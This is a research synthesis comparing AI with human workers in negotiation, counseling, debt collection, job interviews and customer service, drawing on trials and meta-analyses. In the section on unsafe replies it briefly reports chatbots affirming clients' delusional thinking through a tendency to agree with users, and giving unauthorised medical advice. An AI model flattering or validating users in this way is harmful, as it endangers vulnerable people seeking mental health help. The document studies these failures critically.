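The experiments reproduce parts of three jobs. O*NET's tasks for purchasing agents include negotiating and administering contracts with suppliers. Labor relations specialists negotiate collective agreements and handle grievances under them, and mediators guide people in a dispute towards a settlement.

| Test | Could the AI commit anyone? | Parties | Later dealings |
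|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Only in a simulation | 2 | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, to buy and sell real goods | 69 people's agents | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, *PieArena* | Only in a class exercise | 2 | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, *Choose Your Agent* | Yes, for small bonuses, if players delegated | 3 | Only within a short game |
| Yang and Nyarko | No, both people had to accept | 2 and a neutral AI | No |

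A purchasing agent works within limits that the employer sets, and software can work within the same limits. The experiments therefore resemble routine purchasing most closely. Consistent with this, *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) observes that purchasing departments so far use AI negotiators for non-critical spending. A labor relations specialist often can't commit either side, because managers have to approve the terms and union members may vote on them. Negotiators also have to persuade their own side, and none of these experiments included that.

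In these studies, researchers usually gave each side its private information as a list of values. In real work, negotiators also have to find out what their own side wants. For example, a department may not have told its purchasing agent that it needs parts by Friday. Liang and Xu say that they tested how well agents execute a strategy in a known setting, not whether the agents can work out the setting. Anthropic's interviews came closer to the real problem, but the duplicate snowboard shows that a short interview can miss relevant information.

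A game in which three people trade chips has few of the complications of a labor dispute, where a union may represent night and day staff whose interests conflict. Zhu and colleagues list coalitions and ambiguous preferences among the things *PieArena* leaves out. The tests also took place almost entirely in typed messages, the only form of negotiation that the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* expressly allowed for.

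Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of AI agents, leaves repeated contact to future work. A supplier who feels cheated this year may serve other customers first when parts run short next year. In *PieArena*, the AI judge tended to give worse reputation scores to models that claimed a larger share than their opponents. A bad reputation has no consequences in an exercise, but a labor relations specialist will probably face the same union again when the contract expires.

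## Experiments on emotional support and care

Counselors, like labor relations specialists, usually see the same people repeatedly, and their success is harder to measure than the price of a deal. In experiments, readers have rated AI replies as more empathic than clinicians' replies, and chatbots have eased depression somewhat compared with no treatment. Few trials have included human therapists, and those that did have not established whether a chatbot working alone helps clients as much as a competent therapist.

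Care includes emotional support, therapy and physical help, which have different measures of success. Suppose a widower is depressed and unsteady on his feet. A comforting message from a helpline volunteer succeeds if he feels better after reading it. Months of therapy succeed if his symptoms ease and don't return. An aide who helps him bathe succeeds if he is clean and hasn't fallen. O*NET combines all three kinds of work in one activity, Assisting and Caring for Others. Researchers have tested language models on comforting messages and therapy, but chatbot experiments provide no evidence about physical work such as helping someone bathe.

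### Rating a reply

In the simplest experiments, people read answers to patients' questions, some from a language model and some from clinicians, and rate the empathy of each. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one AI model scored significantly higher than the clinicians. In the other two, dermatologists scored higher than the AI models.

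Pooling 13 of the studies, all with versions of ChatGPT, gave AI a lead of 0.87 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a lead of d standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI reply beats a randomly chosen human one with probability

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 0.87, P is 0.73, so the human reply still wins about one comparison in four.

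None of the raters had asked the questions themselves. They were clinicians, students, laypeople or patients standing in for those who had, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question. In only two studies did clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. GPT-4 led by 0.48 in one, and GPT-3.5 trailed by 0.99 in the other. AI led by 1.91 in a study that used questions from Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. AI's advantage may be much smaller against clinicians who know the person they are writing to, though two studies are too few to establish that.

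Longer answers help AI here, as they did in persuasion. When medical students rated answers to questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers beat those of the surgical staff, but its brief answers were not significantly better. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that longer replies get higher compassion ratings. A clinic could use software to write every patient a long reply, which doctors with full inboxes don't have time to do.

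A high rating is weaker evidence of good care than a client's recovery, partly because good treatment can be unpleasant. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do, has socially anxious clients practise the things they fear. In a Swedish trial of CBT for social anxiety, 47% of those who answered the final questionnaire reported more anxiety as a negative effect. A reply that tells a client it is fine to skip a party may sound kinder than one that urges them to go, but a rater who sees only the replies can't know which would leave the client better off a month later.

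Some researchers have experts rate whole therapy sessions instead. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that a chatbot reached the usual threshold for competent CBT, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of 65 sessions, and that scores varied widely between sessions. Limbic, a company that makes mental health software, got a much better result with its own system. Its paper, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, describes live sessions in which 227 people talked to an ordinary language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic concludes that AI can exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance. The licensed therapists are a strong human baseline, and the conclusion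 may be true of technique, but transcript ratings don't measure whether clients got better.

### Trials of chatbot therapy

Clinical trials measure symptoms, and the best-known one tested Therabot, a text chatbot that its developers had fine-tuned with the help of experts. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list.

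*What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a vendor's blog post, reports that symptoms among Therabot users fell over eight weeks by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users felt they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional. This comparison is based only on users' reports, because the trial had no group treated by therapists.

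Percentages like these overstate a chatbot's effect, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. *Anna vs. Judith* tested two versions of an AI therapy chatbot for social anxiety on 102 adults. After four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by 0.54 standard deviations, about 70% as much as chatbot users, who improved by 0.72 with one version and 0.79 with the other. Neither version was significantly better than waiting at that point, but one was a month later.

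A waiting list also can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of getting any attention at all. Four other trials had better comparison groups:

- Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy.
- Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, compared AI and human feedback within an online course.
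- Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, compared a chatbot with student counselors who posed as one.
- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT.

| Trial | People | Weeks | Human comparison | Did the AI group do better than people without treatment? |
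|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults | 8 | None | Yes |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 students | 12 | Group therapy | Yes for anxiety and depression, no for post-traumatic stress |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | 263 adults | 9 | Written feedback from therapists | Yes, but so did people who had the course without feedback |
| Huang and colleagues | 90 young adults | 4 | Student counselors | No |
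| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults | 3 | None | On one of two depression scales |
| *Anna vs. Judith* | 102 adults | 4 | None | Not at four weeks |

Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app that guided users through structured sessions with ChatGPT, which users talked to about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores improved more in both groups than in an untreated group, by 0.47 standard deviations for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT, and the app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. A rater who gave therapeutic conversation an E2, on the grounds that a model needs special software to be useful, would have been wrong about this app. But the trial was small, lasted three weeks and excluded people already in psychiatric treatment.

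*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots, in which depression fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations more among chatbot users than in the comparison groups. By the formula above, a chatbot user would end up less depressed than a comparison participant about 56% of the time. A more cautious statistical method widened the interval around the depression estimate until it included zero, and there was no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

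Another meta-analysis, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, found a larger average effect on depression (0.46 over 11 trials), but it covers somewhat different systems. It includes the 2017 trial of Woebot, a scripted chatbot. Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate harm (0.58).

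### How good were the humans?

Shoshani and colleagues' trial is the largest and, at first sight, the most favorable to AI. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, had fallen by 2.17 points more in the AI group than in the group therapy group, and by 2.15 points more than in the waiting list group. Group therapy must therefore have done about as much for anxiety as waiting. The trial is evidence that the AI reduced anxiety, but not that it matched an effective therapist.

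*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial, reports that group therapy reduced depression compared with the waiting list. Among people who started in the clinical range for depression, 46.5% in the AI group and 26.4% in group therapy no longer met the cutoff afterwards. For anxiety, the figures were 56.5% and 10.4%. A university that can only afford group sessions could reasonably prefer the AI. One-to-one therapy would be harder for the AI to outperform, and a student with a good therapist would need evidence from that comparison before switching.

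In Huang and colleagues' trial, the human counselors were ten undergraduates with three months of training. Participants in both the human and AI groups believed they were chatting with an AI, so differences between the groups had to come from the conversations. Those who talked to the AI rated the benefit of treatment significantly lower, and in interviews participants found the humans more flexible and emotionally supportive. Neither group improved significantly more than people who received no treatment, although the human counselors seemed to help those who completed the program. The trial took place in 2024 but used GPT-3.5, which was already old, so it shows little about current models.

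Hlynsson and colleagues ran the most carefully designed experiment. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course for social anxiety with weekly homework. Two got written feedback from therapists, two got it from OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.1, and one got no feedback. A sixth group was on a waiting list. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and never changed one.

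The main outcome was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Scores started at about 40 and fell to the twenties in every group that took the course. People with AI feedback ended an estimated 1.15 points worse off than people with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had decided to treat AI feedback as no worse only if the whole interval stayed below 3.32 points worse, so the trial failed that test. It had stopped at 263 of a planned 480 participants, and it had only a 50 to 60% chance of passing even if the two kinds of feedback were equally effective. A second analysis gave a 79% probability that the difference was too small to matter, a 17% probability that AI feedback was meaningfully worse and a 4% probability that it was meaningfully better.

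The therapists were a fair but not outstanding baseline, since ten of the 13 were psychology students in their final semester. A bigger problem is that people who got no feedback ended at 24.4, slightly better than the 26.2 of those who got it. If feedback adds nothing, AI feedback will match human feedback however bad it is. Hlynsson and colleagues make this point, and add that only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered the final questionnaire, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from feedback.

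Writing feedback takes a therapist about 20 minutes per patient per week, or three hours over the course. A rater applying the 2023 rubric would ask whether AI could halve that time without loss of quality. The trial's estimates suggest it probably could, depending on how long the psychologist spends reviewing. But by the same estimates, the clinic could also save all three hours without AI by sending no feedback. An exposure score based on time saved therefore can't distinguish a task that AI does well from one that contributes little to the outcome.

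In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Per Carlbring, one of the researchers, says they have not shown that AI can replace psychologists. The team next wants to study whether a psychologist who approves AI drafts can help more patients.

### Who keeps using it

Many participants drop out of trials. In the Swedish trial, 96 of the 176 people who got feedback completed the final questionnaire. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 39% of the therapy app group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, which suggests that a structured program itself leads some people to quit. Human therapists lose clients too, so dropout counts against a chatbot only if it is higher than a therapist's would be with similar people.

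Uptake looks weaker outside research projects. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, cites evidence that engagement with self-directed mental health tools is much lower than in trials. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a study that offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy in London's public health system. Of the 625 patients invited, 99 agreed to take part. The researchers randomised 76 and lost track of 30. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Some patients may have objected to joining a study more than to using a chatbot, and the newest language models may hold people's attention better than Wysa did.

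McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, tested Limbic's generative app against digital workbooks with similar content. People used the app 2.4 times as much and for 3.8 times as long, but after six weeks it was only as effective as the workbooks. An index based on chat logs would have counted the extra use as a success.

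The same gap appeared over a longer period in a trial with new and expectant mothers. Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) reports that a year's access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their symptoms of anxiety or depression. Access alone is a weaker intervention than a scheduled course, but it is what most organisations would offer.

### The same words with a different label

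Readers' ratings of empathic messages depend on who they think wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-generated messages but told some of them that a person had written the message. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, readers found messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them (Hebrew University, 2025). The effect held for different message lengths, delays and language models. Readers who were told that a human had written the message still rated it lower if they suspected the writer had used AI.

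Participants who wanted emotional engagement also consistently chose a person over an AI, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an instant one from a chatbot. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but rate the same text lower when they believe AI wrote it, and prefer human empathy even when they gave AI the higher rating.

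The blind ratings in Howcroft and colleagues' review are a poor guide to how patients would rate AI replies in a clinic, because the clinic would normally have to tell them that they were reading an AI's reply. The reviewers describe an earlier study by Perry and others in which users of an emotional-support chat service rated AI-assisted replies above human ones until they learned that AI had helped.

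Symptoms may be less sensitive to the label than ratings are. Hlynsson and colleagues told half of the people who got feedback the wrong source for it. Before the trial, 74% of those screened thought the treatment would be more credible with human feedback. Yet what participants were told had no detectable effect on their anxiety or on how they rated their working relationship with whoever wrote the feedback.

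The deception worked only partly, however. When participants guessed the source at the end, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those who got AI feedback labeled as human-written averaged 35, so most of them suspected the truth. The groups had only about 44 people each, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The safest reading is that a label can lower someone's opinion of a message without making a structured course of treatment fail.

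*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that expected emotional benefit was the main reason to use a chatbot or a therapist. Doubts about reliability discouraged people from using AI, while affordability mattered most for therapists. Barriers to one pushed people towards the other, so a client who would choose a therapist at equal cost may still end up with a chatbot.

### Unsafe replies

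An average rating can hide rare but disastrous replies. For example, a counselor might write 1,000 replies that each score 3 out of 5, while a chatbot writes 995 that score 4 and five that encourage a client's suicide and score 1. The chatbot would average 3.985, well above the counselor's 3, but those five replies would make it unusable in any clinic.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Chancellor and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded badly to some common and critical conditions. For example, they encouraged clients' delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute to the models' tendency to agree with users. Larger and newer models made the same mistakes, so progress alone may not fix the problem, but the study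 doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would respond.

According to the vendor's post, staff in the Therabot trial had to step in 15 times because of suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct unauthorised medical advice. The trial had 106 users, though several interventions may have involved the same person. The results therefore reflect Therabot with a research team monitoring it, and an organisation that wanted the same results would have to pay for that monitoring. Huang and colleagues also monitored every chat.

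Trials also tend to leave out the riskiest clients. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression, and 11 participants (9.8% of those who answered the question) still reported suicidal thoughts at the end. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the treatment, but a service that admitted everyone would meet such cases more often. Human counselors can't screen these clients out, since O*NET rates assessing the risk of suicide among their most important tasks.

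Clinicians have started to build tests for such cases. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, scored three models' answers to questions from older patients and their caregivers, using raters who didn't know which model had written each answer. They point out that broadly accurate advice can still be unsafe if it overlooks frailty, self-neglect, the use of several medications or a risk of suicide. For example, a counselor who visits a client might notice an empty fridge, which a chatbot can't take into account unless someone mentions it.

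The clearest error rates come from general medicine. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians marked 888 chatbot answers to patient-style questions. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 13.5% unsafe for GPT-4o. Those rates are too high for an unsupervised service, but the questions covered subjects such as internal medicine, not counseling. The percentages also don't show how often a hurried doctor would have done better. The same article reports that a 2026 review of 119 papers catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots, though the reviewers considered it unclear how often any of them occurs.

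Loneliness and dependence are especially hard to study because cause can run in either direction. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have replaced their friends, or they may have turned to it because they had none. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use and following them for long enough. *Structure Matters* (2026), a paper on the design of therapy chatbots, cites one such trial of the psychological and social effects of chatbot use. Most therapy trials would miss dependence because they end within about three months and measure symptoms. They would count a client who felt calmer at week eight as a success, even if the client could no longer get through an evening without the chatbot.

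### A person as part of the service

Some critics hold that a chatbot would do less than a counselor even if it were perfectly safe and said the right words. Moore, Chancellor and colleagues argue that the therapeutic alliance (the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on what they are trying to do) requires human characteristics such as an identity and a stake in what happens. A person's attention is a sign that the client matters to them because they give up time they could have refused to give, whereas software gives up nothing by listening. Rubin and colleagues' results fit this account, because the penalty for the AI label came mainly from messages that emphasised sharing feelings and caring.

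*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Saying that AI can't be empathic because it can't feel therefore holds it to a stricter standard than clinicians face. A counselor may feel very little during the sixth appointment of the day, but if the client recovers, people would still say the counselor had done the work.

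Researchers can measure the alliance, at least as clients perceive it. In the Swedish trial, participants rated it similarly for AI and human feedback, and some who received AI messages wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well. A stronger alliance was associated with lower anxiety later, but the link was weak. A client who rated the alliance ten points higher would score only about 1.1 points lower on the 68-point anxiety scale in the next phase of the course, and Hlynsson and colleagues say this result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. After the trial, the researchers offered to tell participants whether AI or a human had written their feedback, and only about one in five wanted to know.

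That result is evidence against the idea that a person is always part of the service, but it comes from weekly written comments on homework, so it doesn't carry over easily to someone who has just lost a child and wants to talk. Before the trial, 49% of participants said they would prefer a human, 13% preferred AI and 37% had no preference, so about six in ten cared who wrote the comments even on homework.

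The disagreement is partly about what the client wants. If a client wants to be able to speak in meetings, the therapist is a means to that end, and a large enough trial can settle whether a chatbot helps as much. If a lonely client wants a visitor's company, a chatbot would not provide it, even if it produced the same words and the same mood score. An index would be misleading if it recorded this as a gap in capability, and equally misleading if it gave the visitor's conversation a high exposure score because a language model can hold a similar one.

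A home care aide who washes a client usually talks to them as well, and for some clients this may be the only conversation of the day. An agency could shorten visits to just the washing and leave the client with a chatbot for company. Each task, rated separately, might seem to be done as well as before, but the client would spend less time with another person.

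## Field trials of AI in interpersonal jobs

A few organisations have tracked outcomes to compare AI with human staff in debt collection, hiring and customer service. A scripted AI caller collected less money than human staff and left borrowers more likely to miss later payments, while a newer voice agent interviewed job applicants at least as well as recruiters did. In customer service, results depend heavily on when a person takes over from the AI. An agency that gave its clients a chatbot for company would need to follow them for months to learn how it affected them.

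### Debt collection by phone

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online lender in China that used both human and AI callers. They followed more than 22 million overdue debts for at least a year each. The lender's own rules for assigning the debts created two comparisons.

One was a randomised experiment in which the lender drew a random 10% of the larger debts of people who were late for the second time every month. AI callers handled half of these debts from the second to the fifth day past due, and then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half from the start.

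The other comparison used a cutoff of 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay. AI callers kept nearly all debts at or below the cutoff, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above the cutoff are much alike, so a jump in repayment there measures the effect of having a human caller instead of an AI one.

Choi and colleagues measured repayment as

V = (1 / B) × Σ cₜ / (1 + r)^(t − 2)

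B is the amount overdue on day 2, cₜ is the amount repaid on day t, and r is a daily interest rate of 0.066%. V is close to the share of the debt repaid. For example, a borrower who owes 1,000 yuan and pays 600 on day 5 and 400 on day 32 has a V of 0.991. The table shows how many percentage points lower V was with AI callers than with human callers.

| Days past due | AI for four days, then people (larger debts) | AI almost throughout (debts near 300 yuan) |
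|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | 5 |

In the randomised experiment, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5 and shrank to 2 by day 10, after people had taken over from the AI. The estimate of the day-2 gap for small debts is probably too low, because AI also made the first calls to about 80% of the borrowers just above the cutoff.

The remaining 0.7 points are a small difference, but the harm spread to other payments. Among borrowers who still had a payment to make, 60% of those called only by people missed the next one, and the rate was 2.3 points higher among those called first by AI. A smaller gap remained a year later. Less effective human calls didn't have this effect. Borrowers whose first call came from a new employee or at a weekend paid less at first but caught up within days or weeks. But even those calls worked much better than the AI's, so Choi and colleagues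 can't rule out that a person as ineffective as the AI would do the same lasting harm.

Promises may explain part of the gap. Both human and AI callers tried to get borrowers to say when they would pay. In the first call a borrower answered, AI got a promise 21 percentage points less often than people did. Borrowers who promised a person were also 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of that day than borrowers who promised the AI. Choi and colleagues suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Their evidence fits that, but borrowers decide whether to promise, so the two groups who promised may differ in other ways.

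Some of the human callers' lead over the AI came from pressure rather than persuasion. On day 2, people made about six calls to each borrower, while the AI made fewer than five. Until April 2022, people also phoned borrowers' relatives and colleagues far more often than the AI did. After the lender banned such calls in the first days, the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. In the United States, federal rules presume that a collection agency is harassing a debtor if it calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, and they mostly forbid it to discuss the debt with relatives or colleagues. An American agency therefore could not copy the calling practices of either the AI or the people in this study.

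The lender introduced the AI in 2018, and during the study it still sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from scripts, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The most useful upgrade raised collections over the first five days by about 8%, but there was no sign that it reduced the lasting damage. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a current voice model could collect. It is much more useful for judging how long a lender has to track repayments, because a lender that stopped after a month would have missed most of the later arrears.

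By contrast, in two randomised experiments at another loan collection firm, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents collected 49% to 94% more than human employees when their instructions suited the case. Suitable instructions meant showing positive emotions to people who were slightly late and negative ones to people who were late repeatedly. When the instructions didn't suit the case, the AI did worse than the employees because it followed them anyway. The firm didn't tell borrowers they were dealing with AI. This could explain much of the difference from the results at the Chinese lender, whose caller was obviously synthetic, but so could the instructions, and no experiment has varied both.

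AI callers also save wages. When Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the AI's deficit on the smallest debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by size, AI was still slightly behind after a year. A gap of 0.7 percentage points on a debt of 1,000 yuan is 7 yuan, which covers the fixed pay for about six minutes of a person's calls. This margin is small enough that a lender with different wages could get the opposite result. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the AI software and of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers.

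### Job interviews by voice

A recruiter's interview resembles persuasion, negotiation and care in its difficulty, since its value depends on what the other person decides to reveal. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI interviewer with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applications: 40,103 to a voice agent built on a language model, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Both the AI and the human recruiters used the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions.

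Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and 61% had expected its interviews to be worse.

People made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a separate test of language and reasoning, so the trial tested the AI's interviews but not its judgement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also stresses this limit. Another possible explanation for the extra offers is that recruiters were more lenient towards interviews they hadn't conducted. They scored the AI's interviews higher (2.01 out of 3, against 1.90 for their own). But if they had only been accepting weaker applicants, their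 new hires should have done worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to stay a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive.

They attribute the AI's success largely to consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and its questions varied less from one applicant to the next. This explanation is plausible for a call of 10 to 20 minutes that recruiters repeat all day. The advantage might disappear in a search for a hospital director, where the recruiter may have to persuade a reluctant candidate to consider the job.

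The AI succeeded even though it had technical trouble in 7% of interviews and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. In a survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, respondents rated the AI's interviews as less natural than human interviews but otherwise similar. Fewer respondents reported gender discrimination after AI interviews (3.3%) than after human ones (6.0%).

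When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a person, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could call at any hour. They had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than assigning them an interviewer.

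The AI made the hiring process slower overall. Successful applicants had their interview sooner, after a median of 0.32 days instead of 0.51, but then waited 6.69 days for a decision instead of 2.58. Recruiters took longer to get to interviews they hadn't held. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

Jabarian and Henkel also estimated how many interviews it takes to recover a set-up cost F:

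n = F / (cₕ − cₐ)

Here cₕ and cₐ are the costs of one interview by a person and by the AI. With a set-up cost of $10,000, a human cost of $2.48 (their estimate for a low-wage country) and an AI cost of $1.30, the company breaks even after about 8,475 interviews. If the AI costs $3.03, the company never breaks even. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs about $6.37, the company breaks even after about 3,000 interviews even if the AI costs $3.03. These are rough estimates, not the company's accounts, and they leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company.

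Other firms already use such systems on a larger scale. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Its developers made 27 dated groups of changes to its code in just over five months. A randomised trial of Zara that took a year to publish would describe a version the firm no longer used.

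### Customer service with people in reserve

Companies first gave language models to customer service staff as assistants. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced such an assistant in stages, comparing agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

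*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Alibaba, whose shopping platform Taobao was receiving about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders. An AI assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agent could send, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. The higher ratings are therefore not evidence that the service had become better at solving problems.

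Because agents could ignore the assistant, Ni and colleagues separate the effect of having it from the effect of using it:

effect of use = effect of access / share of chats in which agents used it

The average effect of an AI tool across a whole workforce depends on both what the tool can do and how often people use it. For example, if access shortened the average chat by 6 seconds and agents used the assistant in 30% of chats (invented numbers), each use would save 20 seconds on average.

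The top fifth of agents received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers had to come back. These agents were handling several chats at once and spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that had worked well.

In a later experiment at Alibaba, AI agents ran chats themselves, and staff could take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compares the results with those of chats that people handled throughout.

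| How the chat reached a person | Result |
|---|---|
| The problem was beyond the AI | No detectable difference in ratings or repeat contacts |
| Software detected a frustrated or sceptical customer | Longer chats, with lower ratings and worse resolution |
| A worker stepped in before the software raised an alarm | Problems solved and some of the lost goodwill regained |
| It never did | Lower ratings, probably because of the AI's style and not because it failed to solve the problem |

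The chats in each row are not a random sample. Customers who became angry may have had worse problems, and a person might have struggled with them from the start. Still, people who took over late seemed to do no worse on hard refund cases, but they seemed to do worse with angry customers. If distressed clients are like angry customers in this respect, a counselor would help less when called in only after the chatbot has failed.

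Some firms cut staff and then reversed course. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after it launched an AI bot, then withdrew the cuts within weeks because calls had gone up, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human representatives again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*. Klarna kept the chatbot, however. Fortune (2025) reports that the new staff were freelancers and that a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

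The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. It also thinks that wider economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts, so rehiring is a poor test of the technology. Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common the reversals are. None of these firms published a comparison between its AI and its staff, and firms whose chatbots work have no reversal to report. The cases are good evidence that managers misjudged what a particular system could do at a particular staffing level.

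### Selling to shoppers and bargaining with suppliers

Sales are easy to measure, but field trials often lack a human baseline. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan et al., 2025) reports seven randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 at a large international shopping platform. One of them added a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought anything. Sales rose by 16.3%, mostly because more people bought something rather than because they spent more each time. Returns and customer ratings did not get worse, which is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't pushing people into bad purchases.

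The comparison group had no live help before buying, so the experiment didn't test whether the chatbot sells as well as a shop assistant. That may not matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of buyers, since it wouldn't hire an assistant for each of them. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others were consultants to it, but the results are more credible than a vendor's case study because the experiment used random assignment, and because Fang and colleagues also report uses that had no detectable effect on sales, such as rewriting the titles of advertisements.

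Evidence on supplier negotiation is weaker. Walmart and others have used AI to agree terms with suppliers, but published accounts come mostly from companies that sell or use the software, and they include no comparison with human buyers who negotiated similar contracts. A discount alone would not show that the AI negotiated well, because the supplier can make up for it later by delivering more slowly.

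### From a chat window to a working service

In the persuasion experiments, AI relied on long messages that arrived almost instantly. On the phone it has to recognise speech, compose an answer and say it aloud, and each step adds delay and a chance of error. The Chinese lender's AI ended 22% of its calls after a long silence. The interview agent did much better, with a median conversation of 9.6 minutes, so voice is no longer a barrier to a structured conversation, but it could still be a barrier for an AI debt collector that has to interrupt an evasive debtor at the right moment.

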